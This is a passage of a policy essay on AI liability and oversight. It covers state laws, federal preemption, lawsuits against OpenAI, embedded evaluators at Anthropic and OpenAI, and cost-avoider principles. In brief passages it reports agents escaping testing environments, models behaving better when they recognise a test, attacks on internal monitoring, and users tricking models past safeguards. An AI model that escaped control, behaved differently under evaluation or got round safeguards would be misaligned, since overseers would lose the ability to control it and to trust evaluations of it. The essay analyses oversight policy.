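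SB 243 lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The National Law Review calls this a "game-changer" because an earlier California law on bots relied on the state to enforce it. If 10,000 users each proved that one violation had injured them, the company would owe at least $10 million, but it's not obvious what injury a missing three-hour reminder causes. The right to sue will probably matter more when a company has no suicide protocol at all.

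None of the four laws provides every minimum protection on the list. The frontier laws require incident reports and honest statements about catastrophic risk, but they do not give victims a right to sue. SB 243 protects children and lets people sue, but it covers only one kind of product.

### One national rule

Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law, and Congress can stop states from legislating on a subject altogether. But Congress can also set a national standard without preempting stricter state laws. The federal minimum wage, for example, is a floor, and many states require higher pay, which a federal ceiling would forbid.

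On June 4, 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would set national duties for frontier developers but preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that these duties would include protection for whistleblowers.

Under a discussion draft in Congress, states could still regulate how people use AI but could no longer regulate how companies build it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Illinois could presumably still forbid employers to use biased hiring programs, but it could not tell developers how to train them.

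People disagree about what would happen to existing state laws on frontier AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the laws in California and Illinois. That seems to conflict with a ban on state laws about development, since a safety framework governs much of what a developer does before release. If Congress left the wording unclear, the courts would have to decide whether those laws survive.

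The best argument for one national rule is that a model built in California reaches people everywhere. A strict California law could determine what people in Ohio can use, though they have no vote in California. "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines," the sponsors wrote in an op-ed quoted by DLA Piper (2026). O'Bagy, writing for the industry group TechNet, adds that state officials lack the expertise and national security context to set safety standards for frontier models. She is probably right about tests for bioweapons, which may depend on secret intelligence. But the state frontier laws mostly let developers write their own frameworks, and a state can punish false statements without access to secret intelligence.

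Many supporters also worry about the cost of complying with different rules in different states. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in November 2025 that without a federal framework, states would pass "even more confusing and costly regulations" in 2026.

The three frontier laws are largely consistent so far. They share thresholds and definitions, and a developer that reported incidents within 72 hours and hired an Illinois auditor would have done most of what all three require. Each law also has a way to let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead. State laws on the *use* of AI vary more, but the draft would leave those alone. It would therefore remove the laws whose differences cause the least trouble, although a fourth or fifth state might not copy California so closely.

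In December 2025, President Trump also tried to limit state AI laws with an executive order that required his administration to recommend legislation preempting them. Beier argues that a president can't nullify state laws without Congress.

### The case against a weak federal law

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, warned in a 2025 essay that "weak regulation that serves to legitimize" the industry's behavior could be as harmful as no regulation. Its example is a federal law that requires basic disclosures but restricts the states' ability to demand more. The institute doesn't object to federal regulation as such.

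A weak federal law that preempts state laws could do harm. Companies could point to their compliance while changing very little, and Congress would feel less pressure to pass a better law. States could not fill the gap. Without a federal law, Illinois can at least require audits, so a weak one with preemption might leave people in Illinois worse off than none.

The AI Now Institute wants stronger rules instead, including bans on the worst abuses, testing before release, limits on the data that companies collect, and tougher antitrust enforcement. Its more recent *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* urges readers to oppose weak federal standards that would effectively act as a moratorium on state laws.

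In June, AI Now also signed a coalition letter against the Great American AI Act. In the letter, published as Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the signatories conceded that the draft had "some worthwhile provisions" but argued that Congress could pass those separately. They asked Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it", according to the copy that Check My Ads posted. The Consumer Federation of America called the draft's regulatory structure "weak and convoluted" in its *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026). More than 250 state lawmakers have opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws, according to Fortune (2026).

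The argument depends on how weak the federal law is, and the draft is stronger than AI Now's example. It would require independent audits and impose penalties, not just ask for disclosures. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI. Ohioans would gain from it because their state has no frontier AI law. Californians would get federally required audits but might lose SB 53, and their state couldn't try anything new for three years.

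The three years could also be extended. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016. If AI companies got used to a single federal rule, they would have a strong incentive to lobby to make it permanent too.

Congress could avoid most of this by letting states set stricter rules than federal law. Developers would then face some extra requirements, but nobody would lose protection. The main proposals from late 2026 take this approach, including one from Trahan herself.

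### What the courts have heard so far

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. These are the main allegations:

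- OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring.
- It endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.
- It has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

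OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). By early December, no court had decided whether the attorney general's allegations were true or whether the alleged conduct broke the law.

The first allegation fits ordinary consumer law fairly well. If OpenAI made a specific false claim about its monitoring, a court would mainly have to decide whether the claim was likely to mislead people. The second allegation, public nuisance, is more ambitious. A public nuisance interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river. A court can order the people responsible to "abate" it, meaning to remove the danger.

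Lawyers have used nuisance law against dangerous products with mixed results. California courts held paint companies responsible for lead paint in old houses, and the companies eventually settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought nuisance law should not cover the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI may argue that a series of accidental break-ins isn't a nuisance either. California could reply that its case concerns a dangerous activity and not just a product, which seems closer to running a polluting factory.

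If California wins, Hugging Face might not be compensated, because civil penalties go to the government. But the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. A judge could then be supervising safety measures that no legislature or agency has written, which is an awkward way to set a technical standard.

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, alleging that they released and aggressively marketed ChatGPT while hiding serious risks, including risks to children (Fortune, 2026). The Florida Attorney General is relying on the state's deceptive practices act and on common law, which judges develop case by case. These claims also remain allegations.

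Private suits over chatbots have produced a few early rulings. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with one of the company's chatbots. The judge let claims about defects in the app's design proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

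The same month, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had given a journalist an invented accusation that Walters embezzled money, but the journalist didn't believe it, and Walters could not show that it had harmed him. A company can therefore avoid liability even when its chatbot makes a seriously false claim about someone.

### Suing after harm and acting before it

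Lawsuits can address harms that legislators did not predict. Few legislators in 2020 would have written a rule about teenagers falling in love with chatbots, but a court can still consider whether a company took reasonable care. The victim's lawyers can also demand internal documents, which may reveal more than a published safety framework does.

But compensation can't undo a death, and to get it, victims have to know what hurt them and prove it. If someone used a model to design a pathogen, the people who caught the disease might never find out which model. Even in a case like Garcia's, a company can argue that the child was already in trouble or that other people should have stepped in.

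A duty that applies before harm occurs doesn't depend on any of this. California can easily check whether a chatbot company has a suicide protocol before anyone dies. But lawmakers may choose the wrong precaution. A reminder every three hours is easy to require and enforce, but a lonely teenager might dismiss it.

Safety statutes and negligence lawsuits work better together. In many states, breaking a safety statute counts as evidence of negligence if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. A parent suing over a child's suicide can therefore point to SB 243 if the company had no suicide protocol. Without that law, the parent might need experts to persuade a jury that a careful company would have had one. The company may still dispute that the missing protocol caused the death.

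The frontier laws could have a similar effect even though they create no new right to sue. All three leave other legal duties in place, so a victim could still sue for ordinary negligence and use the developer's violation of its own safety framework as evidence. New York's law expressly lets developers argue that someone else was responsible. That defense might be fair if, for example, a bank gave a model too much control over customers' accounts.

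## Universities and independent researchers should do the checking

Lawsuits and safety statutes depend on somebody finding out what an AI model does to people, and most of those with the means to find out work for the companies that sell the models. University researchers and other outsiders lose little by publishing unfavorable findings, and may build careers on them. A developer's favorable safety report may be honest, but readers can't tell whether the developer would have published an unfavorable one. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part 3* states more bluntly that a company cannot credibly evaluate the safety of its own systems, however good its intentions.

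### What universities can offer

Thirteen academics, nearly all at the University of Illinois, argue in *Communications of the ACM* that universities deserve trust because neither politicians nor companies have much control over them. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Social Responsibility, and the Roles of the University* (Bosch, Chan and colleagues, 2024), calls for academics to audit AI systems for regulators, advise on policy and work with companies on ways to find bias. It also calls for universities to give the people AI affects a say in what counts as acceptable, so that technical experts don't decide this alone.

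Bosch and colleagues' most practical suggestion is that tenure committees give credit for public service, such as helping a state agency audit a hiring program. Committees count papers, and a professor who spends a year on such an audit may not have one to show for it.

Academics have found harms that companies had little commercial reason to look for. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The test used about 1,300 photographs and required no inside access. When MIT researchers repeated it about a year later, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, although no law required it.

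Academic scrutiny can be slow, though. Bosch and colleagues mention ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labeled images that was itself created at universities. It had appeared in more than 300 research papers before researchers discovered that images of lighter-skinned people had more pleasant labels. Developers now replace frontier models long before they have received that much study.

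Universities also train the people who do the checking elsewhere. Regulators, auditors and nonprofit evaluators hire from the same graduate programs as the companies, so a shortage of graduates who can test a model would hold back every proposal for outside checks. It isn't clear how best to teach them, and Bosch and colleagues report little research on teaching computing ethics and no consensus on what students should learn.

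Universities' claim to be independent of politics has become less credible. In spring 2025 the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University and froze more than $2 billion for Harvard, in disputes that had nothing to do with AI safety. A judge later ruled the Harvard freeze unlawful, but a professor who depends on federal grants might still hesitate to embarrass a federal agency. This probably matters more for checking CAISI's work than for checking OpenAI's.

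Emerson Collective, a philanthropic and investment organization that wants massive public spending on academic AI, adds that university researchers answer to ethics boards, which companies seldom have. But the boards exist to protect the people who take part in a study, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its findings. For example, a board would check whether students had agreed to talk to a chatbot, but not whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen.

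### Computing power, people and money

Until 2014, academia produced more notable machine learning models each year than anyone else. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI counted 51 from industry and 15 from academia in 2023 (Stanford HAI, 2024). Its AI Index put industry's share at nearly 90% for 2024, although academia was still the leading source of highly cited papers.

Most academics don't have the computers to compete with AI companies. In 2024 a team at Brown University surveyed 50 scientists at 35 institutions, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower. A laboratory with eight good AI chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 1,000 years to perform the 10^26 operations at which California's frontier law begins to apply.

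The shortage of computing power is less of a problem for checking, because testing a finished model means running it, which takes far less computing power than training it. A professor can buy access to a model or download one with public weights. The shortage is most serious when researchers want to know how training produces a dangerous behavior, because they may have to train several versions of a model and compare them.

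Researchers have moved to industry too. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in Science in 2023 that the share of new AI PhDs taking industry jobs rose from about 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020. Some of them do safety research there, so the public doesn't lose their work entirely, but their employers can decide which parts to publish.

Researchers who stay at universities may still depend on the industry's money. In a 2021 study of professors at four leading computer science departments, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. A grant from Google could affect which questions a professor asks, even if the professor's findings about Google are correct. Checking the published papers for mistakes would not reveal that bias.

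Access is probably the hardest limit to overcome, because more money doesn't buy it. When academics want a company's data, their universities' lawyers must negotiate who can see it, for what purposes, and how to reconcile publication with secrecy. Bosch and colleagues recommend Social Science One, which arranged for academics to study Facebook data, as a model. But in 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given these researchers left out roughly half of its American users. An Italian academic noticed the problem because the numbers didn't match a report that Facebook had published separately. Without that report, researchers might have kept using the incomplete data to draw conclusions about the whole country.

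### Computers, legal protection and grants

The main American plan for public computing is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics shared computers, data and software. In 2023 a federal task force put its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024, partly with donations from companies. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and social effects, but a researcher who uses them to test OpenAI's models still relies on the company's goodwill. The Trump administration endorsed a lasting version of the program in July 2025, so the idea has support from both parties. Through 2025, however, Congress had approved nothing close to the $2.6 billion.

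California's version, CalCompute, is at an earlier stage and can't yet run researchers' experiments. SB 53 required a state agency to assemble a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. Even the planning depended on funding from the legislature.

Legal protection for outside testers would be cheaper. Developers' terms of service typically forbid customers to get around a model's safeguards, which safety testers need to try to do. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked companies to promise a "safe harbor", under which they would not sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. Hundreds of people signed a letter of support. Many companies already made similar promises to people who looked for ordinary security holes, but those promises often didn't cover testing whether a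 chatbot would give dangerous advice.

American law has changed only a little. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking statute. Some researchers asked to be exempted from the copyright law against breaking digital locks so they could study bias and other harms in AI models. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, concluding that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms. The government considers such exemptions every three years, so the next round will be in 2027.

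A safe harbor can be abused. Someone testing whether a model helps with bioweapons sends the same messages as someone who wants a bioweapon, so a company that promised to leave all self-declared researchers alone would be easy to fool. Universities could help by registering projects and vouching for the people on them before testing starts. Testers without an institution would need someone else to vouch for them.

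The European Union goes beyond protection and guarantees some access. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to demand internal data from very large online platforms and search engines if they need it to study systemic risks to the public. A national regulator approves the project, so the company can't simply turn down a critic. The rule was written for social media rather than frontier developers, but American legislators could copy its main feature.

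Governments can also pay for research directly. Britain's AI Security Institute started an international fund in July 2025 with £15 million for work on keeping AI under human control. In the United States, the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress rejected most of the cut. Even a threatened cut may make it hard for a laboratory to plan a long study, such as one that follows users of companion chatbots for five years.

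### Evaluators inside the companies

None of these remedies gets an outsider into a developer's offices. Since the release of GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of some models, but this shows them little of what happens during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version is not enough. Some of the worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally, as with the break-in at Hugging Face. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

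An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with staff-like access inside a company. Dario Amodei promised such access at Anthropic in September 2026, and Sam Altman soon did the same at OpenAI. The agreements that followed differ a good deal.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. The six METR employees have office space, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories it defined beforehand, and it decides whether a given fact belongs in one of them.

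A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's assessors. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication or redact confidential information. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. The table compares three of the agreements.

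| Assessor | Team and time | What it can see | Limits on publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
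| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The last restriction, that the public will learn only about models OpenAI has released, is a large one because the models OpenAI keeps to itself may be the most dangerous. Transluce will have access to at least one of these. The nonprofit states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves which staff Transluce sends. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This may be useful because OpenAI has given that committee the power to hold up a release.

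Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a term of their agreement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story before publishing it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

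Employees might not be able to speak freely with outside assessors. If employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contact Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they could have seen what employees tell each other. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

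Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary program but says it falls short of Altman's pledge. Both judgments seem right. A team with four months and access to training records can learn things that no university has been able to study. But it is hard to call the team's access "employee-like" if most employees can't talk to them freely.

### Who pays the assessors

Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR relies mostly on donations and refuses money from AI companies and from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies it studies, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that took offense could withdraw both this access and the desks it provides.

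Anthropic will directly pay evaluators at the consulting firm Accenture because pooled or government funding, which it says would be better, does not exist yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture as a firm probably meets this standard, since it takes in around $70 billion a year, but the partners who run its evaluation business might not, because their careers could depend on keeping one client happy. Together, the two companies plan to spend about $400 million a year. The task force's plan for NAIRR, which would have served American researchers in every field, would have cost about $430 million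 a year.

Goodfire's independence is harder to assess. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had rejected the idea. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but a company that might be sold has a reason not to annoy a likely buyer. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

### What METR could and could not publish

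The first big result from this kind of access came on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and AI use.

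METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. An outsider with only public data could hardly have attempted to estimate AI's share.

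But METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, and perhaps a safety worry for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. The redactions did not change METR's main conclusions about risk, and METR could list much of what was missing.

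The evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. When METR included models from all developers in its main measurement, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A university statistician could help choose between explanations like these, but would need access to the data.

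Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for anyone to "verify" a company's safety claims (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra concludes that evaluators should work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

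Cotra expects two further benefits. Developers could copy each other's safety methods, since they mostly learn about rivals' work from public documents, and the public could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which is difficult if both publish only a verdict. By this standard, the Anthropic assessment is a partial success at best, because readers know what METR concluded and roughly how, but they have to trust METR about the most informative evidence.

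### Have nonprofits taken the universities' place?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a university as an assessor. Anthropic's other assessors are SecureBio and Accenture, and it has held early discussions with Hugging Face. So nonprofits and firms seem to have taken over the checking that needs access to unreleased models.

Independent research groups have some advantages over universities. In August METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. It can hire engineers full-time and send them into a company within weeks, while a professor has classes to teach and a doctoral student needs results to publish. Many American universities also refuse contracts that let a sponsor suppress findings, though they accept short delays. They might well reject Transluce's restriction on internal-only models. The policy is admirable, but it keeps academics from taking part.

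Nonprofits have also published unwelcome results. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that automated AI research posed limited risk and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR can also compare rivals that would not open their records to each other. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models, although each approved which of its non-public facts could appear.

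*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and is too close to Anthropic socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. More money may solve the staffing problem, but it won't do much about friendships in a field so small that nearly everyone who understands frontier models knows someone who builds them.

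Universities would be more independent of developers. A tenured professor who offends a developer keeps their job, their salary and most of their research program, whereas an evaluator that loses its access may lose the main thing its donors pay for. Professors also study a wider range of harms. The autumn agreements are mostly about whether models deceive, escape or evade control. A parent would learn very little from them about how a companion chatbot affects a lonely teenager, which a psychologist could study without a developer's cooperation.

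It might be sensible for nonprofits to collect evidence inside the companies and for academics to examine it afterwards. This would work only if the academics could see the evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that evaluators' results are hard to compare because their methods are inconsistent, and that repeating a test may require a model's weights. An approved group of academics could at least read the unredacted evidence under a duty of confidentiality, as the auditors in Illinois will read unredacted documents.

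### Advice without authority

Researchers can tell a developer that its model is dangerous, but they can't force it to act. METR once clarified that it hadn't meant to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight. Gyges makes a related complaint about embedded assessors, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei compared the plan to bank supervision, but banks can't dismiss their examiners.

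One reply is that researchers can do the checking well without also making the decisions. In 2014 a small team at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of diesel cars on the road and found that two Volkswagens emitted far more pollution than in laboratory tests. The team had no power over Volkswagen, but California and federal regulators followed up. Volkswagen offered excuses for more than a year and confessed to cheating only after the regulators threatened not to approve its next year's cars. The affair eventually cost the company more than €30 billion. Exposing the cheating took both groups, since the regulators had been approving the cars for years without noticing it.

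American AI researchers have no regulator like that to act on their findings. If an academic found a similar problem in a frontier model, CAISI could repeat the test but could not block the model. The academic would have to hope that bad publicity, a lawsuit or conscience led the developer to act.

The European Union gives researchers slightly more power. Its AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the AI Office when they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert doesn't stop a release, but it can lead the Commission to use its powers over the developer. Elected governments remain responsible for the decision, which seems right because the scientists are unelected.

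Congress could address Gyges's complaint by giving assessors a legal right to stay. A developer would then need a regulator's permission to remove an assessor, and the assessor could take disputes over redactions to someone outside the company. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes.

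## By what principle should duties be assigned?

Whether outsiders can test a model well is a question of fact. Whether a university *ought* to do the testing, or a company ought to pay when the testing fails, also depends on a principle for assigning duties. The five positions rely on several principles, often without naming them:

- Control: whoever can change a system should answer for what it does.
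- Knowledge: whoever understands a danger best should deal with it.
- Cheapest prevention: whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost should do so.
- Profit: whoever gains from an activity should bear its costs.
- Democratic authority: people who answer to voters should decide how much danger the public lives with.

All of these principles have roots in law or ethics. Courts often impose a duty of care on people who have the power to prevent a foreseeable harm. They also expect more of experts, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that courts would hold AI developers to a higher standard than ordinary users. Under an old legal maxim, whoever takes the benefit should take the burden. Wheeler's case for a government regulator rests on democratic authority.

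Universities meet few of these criteria. They don't control frontier models or make much money from them, they don't answer to voters, and they usually know less about a given model than its developer does. Their main qualification is independence, which is a good reason to let them check a fix but not to make them responsible for it.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The principle of assigning duties to whoever can prevent harm most cheaply has the most developed theory. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi set it out in his 1970 book, *The Costs of Accidents*. In *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), Judge Richard Posner writes that people used to think the only economic question about accidents was how best to compensate the victims. Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that the law also affects how people behave before an accident happens.

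Calabresi thought accident law should mainly minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, while taking account of the expense of running the system. The law should therefore make the "cheapest cost avoider" responsible, even if another party behaved worse.

Posner admires the framework but complains that Calabresi called negligence law absurd without studying how it worked, and never settled on a replacement. Later research suggested that negligence law does reduce accidents. Calabresi also asserted that compensating injured workers regardless of fault had greatly reduced workplace accidents, but Posner replies that it may have increased injuries by making workers less careful. The same caution applies to AI. A legislature can use Calabresi's principle to decide what to measure, but nobody has good figures yet for what most AI precautions cost or how much harm they prevent.

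### One developer and a thousand deployers

An example with invented figures shows how the principles can lead to different assignments of duties. Suppose that 1,000 businesses use one developer's model to answer customers' questions about medicines. The model sometimes gives the wrong dose, which causes $50 million of harm a year, spread evenly among the businesses. The developer could retrain the model for $12 million a year and prevent 80% of the harm. Or each business could pay $20,000 a year for a filter that sends questions about doses to a pharmacist, which would prevent 90% of the harm to its own customers.

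| Who acts (invented figures) | Cost of prevention | Remaining harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Developer | $12 million | $10 million | $22 million |
| All 1,000 deployers | $20 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| Developer and all deployers | $32 million | $1 million | $33 million |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider, but only by a small margin. If the filter cost less than $17,000, having the deployers act would be cheaper. Checking compliance also costs money, and inspecting one developer would cost a regulator less than inspecting 1,000 businesses.

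The answer also depends on the harm being evenly spread. If 100 online pharmacies caused $40 million of it, filters at those 100 alone would cost $2 million and leave $14 million of harm. The total of $16 million would be lower than any in the table, but a law that treated all deployers alike could not require filters at only those 100.

American courts often judge negligence by a test from Judge Learned Hand, under which a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. This test doesn't settle who should have acted in the example. If nobody acts, everyone fails it, because the developer has skipped $12 million of retraining that would prevent $40 million of harm, and each deployer has skipped a $20,000 filter that would prevent $45,000. But once the developer has retrained the model, a filter prevents only $9,000 of harm per deployer and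 isn't worth buying.

In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that courts instead ask which party was best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and then act on the answer. Courts would not have to weigh those costs themselves. An article from the Cato Institute similarly argues that car manufacturers should bear the cost of accidents because they are best placed to reduce it and insure against it, whereas courts and drivers are poorly equipped to judge such trade-offs.

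The other principles lead to different conclusions. Under the control principle, the developer is responsible for the model and each deployer for its own product, which could mean paying for both fixes. The knowledge principle also supports giving responsibility to both, since the developer understands the model's flaw and the deployers know which customers are taking dangerous drugs.

To apply the profit principle, suppose the developer earns $30 million a year from these deployers, who together save $90 million by using the model. If losses were divided in the same proportion, the developer would bear a quarter of them. Retraining would then save it only $10 million in damages, so it would not spend the $12 million that retraining costs. Each deployer would save $33,750 by spending $20,000 on filters, so they would all buy them, and the total cost would be $3 million higher than necessary.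 Sharing losses by profit here gives the cheapest cost avoider too little reason to act, even though it may seem fair.

The parties might fix this by contract. A deployer that had to pay for all the harm to its customers would gain up to $15,000 a year from using a retrained model instead of a filter, and retraining costs only $12,000 per deployer. The developer could therefore charge more for a safer model. This works if deployers can tell that the model is safer and have some bargaining power. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim reports that participants at a Singapore roundtable worried that developers would offer "take it or leave it" terms because deployers had few alternatives.

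Putting the whole loss on the developer has a drawback too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), following the economist Steven Shavell, warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little in preventing it. A deployer with nothing at stake might not even add a $100 warning label.

Democratic authority matters when choosing between retraining the model and buying filters, though it doesn't settle who should do either. The developer's retraining leaves twice as much harm as the deployers' filters. Voters might prefer to spend the extra money on filters, particularly if some of the remaining harm is patients' deaths. An economist can estimate a monetary value for those deaths, but a legislature has a better claim to decide whether to accept it.

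### When the model helps an attacker

Now suppose, again with invented figures, that criminals use the same model to break into hospitals and water companies, and that this would cause $500 million of harm a year without precautions. The developer could spend $40 million on detecting and refusing such requests, which would stop 70% of the harm. The 1,000 deployers could again spend $20 million on filters, but this would stop only 2%, because few criminals would attack through a pharmacy's chatbot. The 50,000 possible victims could stop 60% by improving their own security, but at $8,000 each this would cost $400 million.

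The developer is now the cheapest cost avoider by a wide margin. Its safeguards bring the total down to $190 million, while either alternative costs more than the harm it prevents, although better security would also protect the victims from other attacks. If the developer had published the model's weights, however, the criminals could remove the safeguards, and it would have been cheaper to prevent the harm before publication.

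| Principle | Wrong doses | Help with a cyberattack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Developer and deployers, each for its own part | Developer, unless the attacker has the weights |
| Knowledge | Developer for the model, deployers for their customers | Developer for the model, government for the attackers |
| Cheapest prevention | Developer, narrowly | Developer, by a wide margin |
| Profit | Mostly deployers | Developer |
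| Democratic authority | A legislature decides how much harm is acceptable | National government decides, since the victims may not be customers |

Attackers deserve most of the blame, but they may be abroad and have no money. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers a developer's likely defense, that a user who tricked the model past its safeguards broke the chain of causation. It would accept this defense only if the trick was sophisticated, since otherwise a developer could install weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them.

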